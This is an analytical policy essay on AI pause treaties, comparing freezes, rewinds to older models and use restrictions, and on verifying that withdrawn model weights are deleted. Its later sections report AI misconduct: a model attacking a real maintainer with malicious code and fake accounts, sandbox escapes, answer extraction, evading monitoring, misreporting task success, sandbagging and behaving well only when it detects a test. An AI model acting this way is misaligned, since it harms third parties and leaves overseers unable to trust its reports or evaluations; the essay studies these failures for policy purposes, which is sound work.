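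The margin may shrink even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both the leader and its closest follower obey. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years of compliance, or 5.8 if a full-speed AI takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18. So a treaty that began with a one-year margin could lose half of it within two years if its limits were never adjusted. By contrast, the limits on Iran's nuclear program were meant to last 10 to 15 years.

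Adjustable capability limits would make a hospital or a bank hesitate to build its work around a model that an authority might soon destroy. They could also encourage leaks. A company whose best model is Model 7 could anonymously publish an efficient algorithm and force its competitor to destroy Model 8, and a state that was behind would have the same temptation. Negotiators could reduce this temptation by having the authority respond to leaks with tighter chip limits for everyone, but they would then give up the main attraction of an adjustable capability limit.

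### Other proposals to withdraw existing models

Stop AI, an American protest group that practises civil disobedience, wants a far deeper rewind, in which governments would destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its reasoning resembles the breakout argument. A model that can learn tasks nobody programmed it for might in principle learn to automate AI research, which could quickly lead to superintelligence.

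As a first step, Stop AI would destroy every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold suits the group's goal poorly because it would spare DeepSeek-R1, which is more capable than GPT-4 but took less than half that much compute to train. The group expects better algorithms to require a lower threshold, and it proposes 10¹² FLOP as a precaution. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about a thousandth of a second. The group seems to have confused total operations with operations per second, because it compares the figure to the speed of IBM's Watson computer, 80 teraFLOPS.

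A bill in the US Congress would withdraw models by ability instead of by date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In an article critical of the bill, Reason concludes that it would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories are developing now.

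The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), is less explicit. It proposes a federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier models and the destruction of superintelligence, but does not mention destroying the models of 2026. However, it counts a system as superintelligence if someone could "easily" modify it to match human abilities across many fields. This is close to a breakout test, which judges a system by how near it is to the forbidden level. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement.

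*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes withdrawal, though as a scenario and not as a recommendation. In the scenario, governments recognise one AI system as a major problem, shut it down and delete every copy. They treat the episode as a warning and then restrict new training. The scenario assumes that the deletion works.

### The violator's starting point

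The breakout argument needs the same assumption, because a rewind lengthens the breakout time only if the violator starts from the permitted model. *AI breakout time* gives two reasons to think it would. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, out of customers' reach. Competitors, especially in China, also rely heavily on distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one), and they could no longer distill from the strongest models if those models disappeared.

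The essay acknowledges that destroying closed models can push violators back only as far as the best model with freely downloadable weights, since anyone can start from it. It estimates that this model is only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

In the illustration, a rewind from 80 to 60 per cent raises the breakout time from seven months to 21 for a violator who gave up the newer model as the treaty required and only then decided to cheat. A violator who secretly kept a copy would still need seven months, while the inspectors believed they had 21.

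## The case for keeping new models but restricting what they do

A treaty could keep the newest models in service but forbid anyone to use them for the work that makes them dangerous, which most supporters of this middle position take to be AI research. Under a rewind, a hospital would lose the newest model because a laboratory elsewhere might use it to build a stronger one. Use restrictions would let the hospital keep the model and forbid only the laboratory's use.

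Keeping new models but restricting what they do suits companies that depend on selling access to their best models. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026. Both companies were planning very large share offerings at the time, though OpenAI had postponed its own.

### The nine-month rule

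In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would in effect rewind companies to older models for AI research, but not for other uses. The group calls nine months its best guess. It wrote the rule for American law but thinks it is also promising for an international agreement.

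The permitted level rises each month as more models turn nine months old. Because training ends before release, the 2026 models would qualify no later than nine months after their release dates.

| Qualifies for AI research by | Model | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Below 159 |
| 23 January 2027 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 9 March 2027 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
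| 9 August 2027 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The rule would slow progress most if each model could quickly build the next. Suppose a model needed a month to produce a better successor. Without the rule, a company could go through twelve generations in a year. With it, the company would have to wait nine months before using each new model to build the next, so a generation would take ten months. But if humans still did most of the work and a generation took three years, the rule would barely matter. AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI can speed up AI research much, since they would expect it to slow progress very little.

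The group also worries that a model with aims of its own could sabotage its developers' research or train its successor to share those aims. Keeping the newest models out of research delays the point at which a model used there would be capable of either. The public would probably get new models before companies used them for research, which would give society more time to react. The rule doesn't require companies to release their models, but a company that can't use its new model for research has more reason to sell it.

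### Why a pause would need a fixed cap

The nine-month rule depends on companies continuing to train new models. If a pause began on 5 December 2026 and nobody finished a model after that, every existing model would be old enough by 5 September 2027, and companies could use all of them for whatever AI research the treaty still allowed. A treaty that bans stronger models would therefore need a fixed limit, such as a cut-off date for models used in research.

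AI Futures Project mentions another fixed limit, a ban on using models above a certain capability level for AI research. It thinks this could work within one country only if the level were fairly high, presumably because companies under a low cap would eventually fall behind foreign competitors. A treaty that also bound those competitors would remove much of this problem.

Someone would still have to measure capability, and a company might train its models to do badly on tests of research skill. The group thinks evaluators could catch this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of such training. A model's age is easier to check, as long as the company keeps honest training records.

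### Rules on how companies use their chips

Governments could also slow AI research by limiting how much computing power companies use for it. AI Futures Project proposes that a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group would adopt either both minimums or the nine-month rule, though it would allow the rule to be combined with the safety minimum.

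A company could get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model, counting that as serving a customer, and buying the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from customer use.

Safety research is harder to define, because most research improves both safety and capability. The proposal avoids having to define it by requiring companies to publish their code and results, with approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that did capability research as safety research would pay for it alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But it might also keep its best code out of published experiments, making the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would start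 at about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise the figure once the arrangement worked.

AI Futures Project modelled what would happen if the 70 and 25 per cent minimums took effect once AI could fully automate software engineering. The minimums would leave 5 per cent of each company's computing power for capability work. AI Futures Project assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent, bringing the effective share to a tenth. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than these minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

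The direction of that result follows from the rules, because a nine-month lag leaves researchers further behind the frontier when models improve faster. At the frontier's usual pace, researchers would be using models about 10.5 points behind it on Epoch AI's index, and at twice that pace the gap would be 21 points. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it depends on how much AI speeds up research.

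The group wants most of the delay to come late, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety work. It would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might cap this at, say, 1 per cent a month. A company that caught a model sabotaging its research would then have a strong incentive to withdraw it, whereas the nine-month rule would treat it like any other model of its age. But the limit would depend on the assessors' judgement, which the group admits a malicious or incompetent government could abuse more easily than a simple count of chips.

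### Limits that begin at a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would not restrict AI research yet. It wants the government to work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or making society more resilient. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster under this "if-then" approach than it does today.

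The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would draft the thresholds after hearing from companies and outside experts. It would also plan how to move the researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable.

A threshold may be easier to agree on than an immediate limit, because people who expect no great acceleration in AI development also expect never to reach the threshold. OpenAI has taken a similar position, saying in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

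It is hard to know when that point has come. IFP proposes no figure for the threshold, and in August 2026 it found only limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress. METR's estimate that the pace had doubled at Anthropic came only in November. IFP expects that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, leaving a government little time to measure it, agree on what it meant and act.

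AI Futures Project would start aggressive limits by roughly the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start the limits now.

An international if-then agreement would also need inspectors who could identify dangerous research and leave other research alone. IFP considers the technology for this immature and optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. IFP warns that without this technology, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing".

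### Judging what a model is used for

To enforce a whitelist, inspectors have to establish which model is running. This is technically difficult, but it is a factual question about a file. To enforce a use restriction, they also have to judge what the work is for. A weather service and an AI laboratory might send identical requests to speed up a program that multiplies large tables of numbers.

AI Futures Project would put auditors inside the companies with the same access as employees, so they could see who was asking and why. It thinks the auditors could learn to recognise AI research "with some iteration". It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

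In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. This is only a partial precedent, because those evaluators assess risk, and sorting a whole company's daily AI use into permitted and forbidden work would be a much larger job.

Auditors inside the laboratories would also miss much of what customers do. While the newest models are on the market, a start-up or a foreign laboratory can rent one and use it to help with AI research. The seller can try to block such requests, as Anthropic did with Fable, but customers can distill the model by training their own on its answers to innocent questions. If anyone can download the weights, nobody can supervise how the model is used.

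The group admits that rival states would need stronger checks than a single country would. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors, and each might demand more access than a domestic regulator would need. A state could also tamper with the hardware in its data centres, which the group thinks a company is unlikely to do. If the two countries had made no preparations, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

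With preparation, they could refit data centres so that the chips can run models but not train them. This would not enforce the nine-month rule, because designing experiments or writing training code only requires running a model. The group still wants an international agreement, because it expects China to catch up about a year after the United States stops, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

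A use restriction also does little to lengthen the breakout time, because it mainly slows companies that comply with it. A company that obeys the nine-month rule still has the newest model on its own servers, and can start using it for AI research the day it decides to cheat. In the earlier illustration, a company holding the 80 per cent model would still break out in seven months, even if the law had let it use only the 60 per cent model for research.

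### AI 2040's Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a treaty that keeps AI in use while governments control how it develops. Its recommended course, Plan A, is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that under the deal the two governments would move the world's AI chips into data centres that both could audit. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Companies could train stronger models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those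 models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A is looser than a freeze because frontier models keep improving, but it involves far more inspection. It would also prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Laboratories would have to publish what they do in their training data centres, but not in those that serve customers.

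The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which uses of chips to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents argue and bargain until they agree to ban it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but use restrictions invite such disputes because negotiators must decide whether to allow each new technique, whereas they could settle most of a list of existing models once.

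The same essay also warns that under Plan A, governments would have the technical means to read almost everything people ask AI to do. The strongest privacy guarantee, under which the provider keeps no record, would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. But auditors can't restrict uses they can't see, so more privacy would make use restrictions harder to enforce. A whitelist has less of this problem, because inspectors don't need to know what customers ask a permitted model.

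Another danger is that computing power builds up while the limits hold. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's chips would have about a hundred times as much total computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about a hundred times more again by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, one that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

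Plan A relies on the threat that if one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and expect to lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that any government would carry out this threat and prefers to begin by limiting chips. The nine-month rule doesn't require more chips, so a treaty could combine it with a chip limit.

The Plan A team is not optimistic either. Its members individually put the plan's probability of happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and they estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

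## Are the newest models too dangerous to keep?

A rewind would give up the models of late 2026 for little gain if they are safe, while a freeze would leave them in use even if they are dangerous. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model could in principle settle the matter. Its tests are whether a model can cause harm directly, substantially help develop a harmful model, or be modified to do either. Barnett believes that no existing model meets any of these tests, but he also writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. The test of substantial help, which matters most to supporters of a rewind, is therefore very hard to apply. He also words this test in two ways. At first a model only has to "substantially aid" the development of harmful models, but later it has to automate AI research well enough to lead to one.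 The models of late 2026 plausibly meet the looser version but probably not the stricter one.

### Help with AI research

METR mainly measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in time taken by skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

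A model with a 27-hour time horizon can't stand in for a researcher for about three and a half working days. The tasks behind these figures have answers that a computer can check, and METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

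Models also do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models did better in an Anthropic experiment, described by IFP, that had them propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given similar time, though two people are a very small comparison group.

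A model can be poor at choosing research directions and still make researchers much faster. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is close to what negotiators would want to know, because it measures how much speed a team loses by going back four months. But it covers only one task, of the kind models are best at, and a whole research programme that spent much of its time waiting for chips would slow down less.

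In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share deserves some scepticism.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on models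 that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures of capability. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Supporters of a freeze can take some comfort that the speed-up may be limited to these fields, though much of AI research is programming.

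If AI use accounts for most of a doubling in a leading laboratory's pace, then the models substantially aid whatever that laboratory builds next. That meets the looser version of Barnett's test of substantial help, provided the next models, or the ones after them, are dangerous. It does not meet the stricter version, because people still supervise the work and choose most of its direction. Davidson (2026) similarly separates two questions in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He notes that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, but that this shortage could still come later.

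None of this shows when a model will meet the stricter version. If Claude's share of the research can go from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, a model that leads most of the research could be a release or two away. A laboratory might already have one. A freeze that took effect after such a model was built would keep the kind of model that Barnett thinks governments could hardly contain.

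### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Hacking is the best-documented ability that could cause direct harm. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

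This isn't a catastrophe in Barnett's sense. A better tool for exploiting flaws could do a great deal of damage, but defenders can use it too, and Anthropic restricted access at first so that selected organisations could secure their software. The model's departure from the trend is more worrying. Extrapolating from earlier models, one would not have expected that level of capability until about November 2026. The next model could jump by as much, in hacking or in something worse, and the parties to a treaty that allowed it to be built would find out only afterwards. A freeze would prevent that jump, though it would leave the existing model in use.

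The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. IFP points to research in which available models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting matters because a novice who follows a published protocol often fails without knowing why. But written questions can't show whether a novice with a model's help would succeed in the laboratory, obtain the materials, or release a virus before being caught. To learn that, researchers would have to watch novices do harmless laboratory work with and without a model.

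Nobody has shown that the newest models let a novice build a biological weapon, but the companies say they cannot rule it out. Whether that is reason enough to withdraw the models depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Judging by his confident statement about existing models, Barnett seems to place it on those who want to withdraw them, although by MIRI's own comparison to driving in fog it would fall on those who want to keep them.

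Barnett's tests on modification make the burden heavier. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, so anyone who stole the weights could probably run it without them. A skilled team could also post-train the model on the exact skill it wanted. The results above show what a model can do as its developer built it, which is a lower bound on what someone breaking a treaty could get it to do. None of them measures how much that kind of post-training would add.

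### Conduct in tests and in ordinary use

A capable model is more dangerous if it does harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though, when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

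Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and Anthropic's own tests show the same improvement. One test puts models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they are supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

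These figures are a problem for a rewind based on dates. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5 on 9 June, so an end-of-June cut-off would keep it and withdraw Mythos 5.2, leaving people with a weaker model that broke out of its sandbox about twelve times as often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same problem. METR (2026) evaluated its final version by 26 June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Negotiators could remove badly behaved models from the list one by one, but they would then have to judge conduct as well as age, and companies would dispute every judgement.

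Ordinary use is less artificial than testing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of them, and severe misrepresentation of success in about as many. In one case, the model deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. A 2 per cent rate is high for a model that does a quarter of a laboratory's research. Although a false report about a test file is not catastrophic, a few false reports about safety experiments could mislead the people who decide whether to continue.

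There is less evidence about models that the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing finished models could not have caught the OpenAI break-out of July, because it arose much earlier in development. A freeze that allows unreleased models or checkpoints would therefore keep some whose behavior hardly anyone outside the company has examined. Even for finished models, outside checks have been limited. When METR staff reviewed Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, they worked only from the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

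### Why awareness of tests weakens good results

A behavioural test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. If the model detects that it is being tested, a low rate of bad behaviour could mean that it has improved, or that it behaves well only when it detects a test.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic also looks for such awareness inside the model, since the model may not mention it. Using that method, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.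 In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema collects these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Suppose that in 96 of every 100 runs a model suspects it is being tested, and that it always behaves well when it does. An overall failure rate of 3.1 per cent would then mean that it misbehaved in 3.1 of the other four runs, or more than three-quarters of them. This is a worst case that combines figures from two different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is. But the 3.1 per cent figure alone can't rule out the worst case.

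A small experiment by the LessWrong writer peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly. On an obvious trap, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when given one added line stating that the environment was a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The writer did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, some of the newest model's good conduct depends on what it believes about its situation, so the older model's results are easier to trust, even though they are worse.

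Models might also behave differently on capability evaluations than on alignment evaluations. One of the studies in METR's *Notes*, from November 2026, used AI agents to explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the temptation looked planted. A model that can do this could get good scores on both by showing its full ability on capability evaluations and restraining itself on alignment evaluations. Developers would then see the very capable and very well-behaved model they hope for.

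All this weakens MIRI's argument that people have already tested the existing models. Fable 5.2 has been in ordinary use for less than a month, which is little time to make up for gaps in testing.

### How far back is far enough

Time horizons give the clearest comparison between models released at different times. The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last is an estimate that Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

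| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 27-hour figure for late 2026 comes from a newer set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others in this table. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month rewind would divide them by about 5.7, reducing 27 hours to a little under five.

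These numbers are too imprecise for choosing a cut-off to the nearest month. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time holds up well, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

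For research ability, Anthropic's estimate suggests a cut-off around February 2026, when Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research. An end-of-June cut-off, or the withdrawals proposed in *AI breakout time*, would leave Fable 5 in use, which gave a 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. Even February may be too late, because part of the rise in Claude's share since then could come from better tools and from staff learning to hand over more work, and a violator could use both with an older model.

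A cut-off would remove the jump in hacking only if it fell before Mythos Preview finished training, which was some time before the model's limited rollout in April 2026. A cut-off at the end of December would probably exclude Mythos Preview. No cut-off date would remove bad conduct, because older models cheat as well. A rewind mainly limits how much harm models can do when they cheat.

Rewinding to older models helps least with biological risk. Companies already had doubts about their models on this front when MIRI explained its treaty thresholds, so even an end-of-2025 cut-off would probably leave some of those models in use. Going back far enough to be sure of excluding them might mean giving up every model released since early 2025 or even earlier, and it still wouldn't remove any ability that someone could get from weights already free to download.

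Evaluators can measure older models better, which is another argument for going back further than the evidence strictly requires. METR warns that its older tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Measuring how long humans take on just 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people per task, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If a model fails at tasks of a few hours, evaluators can show cheaply that it lacks an ability, but they often can't do this for the newest models, and the cost of trying rises with each release.

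## Can a withdrawn model be shown to be gone?

Under a freeze, states have to show that they are not training stronger models. Under a rewind, they also have to show that they no longer have certain files, which is much harder because a file can be hidden on a single disk. If OpenAI told Chinese inspectors that it had deleted GPT-6.2 Astra, it could let them search every disk it declared, but it couldn't prove that there were no others. A Chinese laboratory would have the same difficulty with American inspectors.

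### Where copies survive

Barnett puts the best open models at about one terabyte, but some are now larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. Even a closed model ten times as large would fit on one of the larger data-centre hard drives.

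Developers make many copies of a model before they finish it. During training, groups of chips each hold their own copy of the weights, and engineers save checkpoints. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, so a company that deleted only the final version could still have a model almost as good.

Serving customers creates still more copies. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about twenty H100s just to hold its weights, so a company that served it on 100,000 H100s could have as many as 5,000 copies running at once. Some would probably be in other companies' data centres. Engineers also make compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and post-trained versions for particular jobs. These files differ from the original, so a search for exact copies would miss them.

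A company acting in good faith could probably find most of these copies, though it might overlook an old backup or a researcher's experiment. It can't delete copies it doesn't know about, and Barnett warns that someone may have stolen the weights before any monitoring began. An intelligence service that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet, and its government's treaty negotiators might not know about the theft.

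The developer could also cheat. Barnett finds that even tamper-proof records of everything that happens during training would not prove that the model was gone, because someone might still extract the weights from the hardware. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. Its government might help, or might keep its own copy at a military site that it refuses to open to inspectors.

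Keeping a copy costs almost nothing and protects a state in case its rival has kept one, so two governments could each decide to keep one even if both wanted the treaty to work. Barnett concludes that verifying deletion is an unsolved problem. He would at least monitor what the developer of a dangerous model runs and watch for theft, though he accepts that this might come too late.

A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls current techniques insufficient, estimates that better ones are one to five years away, and doubts that the approach will work at all for advanced models. Even if it did, inspectors would still need to know that nobody had kept the unedited version.

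### What a machine can prove about its own memory

Since 2010, computer scientists have been designing ways for a machine to prove that it has erased its memory, mostly to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier makes the machine fill its memory with data it cannot compress, then asks for samples of that data. A machine that had kept anything else would not have room for all the new data and would get some of the samples wrong.

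The machine could cheat by getting the answers from a second machine. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that this trivially defeats the older protocols, so most designers assumed that the machine was cut off from outside help. The paper's protocols assume only that communication with the second machine is relatively slow.

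These methods were developed for very small devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three devices, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols were practical, although the slower devices could take several seconds. The researchers did not aim to make erasure irreversible, so someone with physical access to the device and advanced forensic tools might still recover the old data. That risk matters far more when removing a dangerous model than when removing a virus.

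samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes an attempt by the engineering firm Amodo Design to apply the method of Bursuc and colleagues to AI servers. It works as follows:

1. The inspector sends the machine a short random key.
2. The machine uses the key to compute a long series of values, most of them dependent on earlier ones, and writes them across its memory.
3. The inspector asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

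The time limit stops the machine from deleting values and recomputing them on request. The processor in the tests could do about 40,900 of the basic calculations in a millisecond. The engineers therefore arranged the series so that recomputing any value the inspector could request would take at least 65,536 calculations.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory. Tests on Nvidia H200 chips suggest that overwriting the working memory of one tray of GB200s, a newer Nvidia product, would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. The drive in the tests was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Inspectors couldn't skip the disks, because 15 terabytes is enough to hold nine copies of Kimi K3.

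They would also have to wipe all the connected machines at the same time, or the operator could avoid the wipe by moving the file between machines. The wipe will always miss some memory, since the machine needs an operating system to carry it out. samdorey expects to get the missed memory below a gigabyte. That is far too little to hold a large model, but a big data centre has thousands of servers, and a gigabyte on each of about 1,560 of them could together hold all of Kimi K3.

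*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a wider inspection system for rival states, which would record the traffic on a data centre's network and recompute samples of the work. Memory wiping would be one of its defences. Cankaya notes that the inspector must know how much memory each machine has and make sure it isn't fetching data from other servers. Disconnecting the machine from the network would ensure this. Precise timing might too, because a server reads its own memory in roughly a tenth of a microsecond but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

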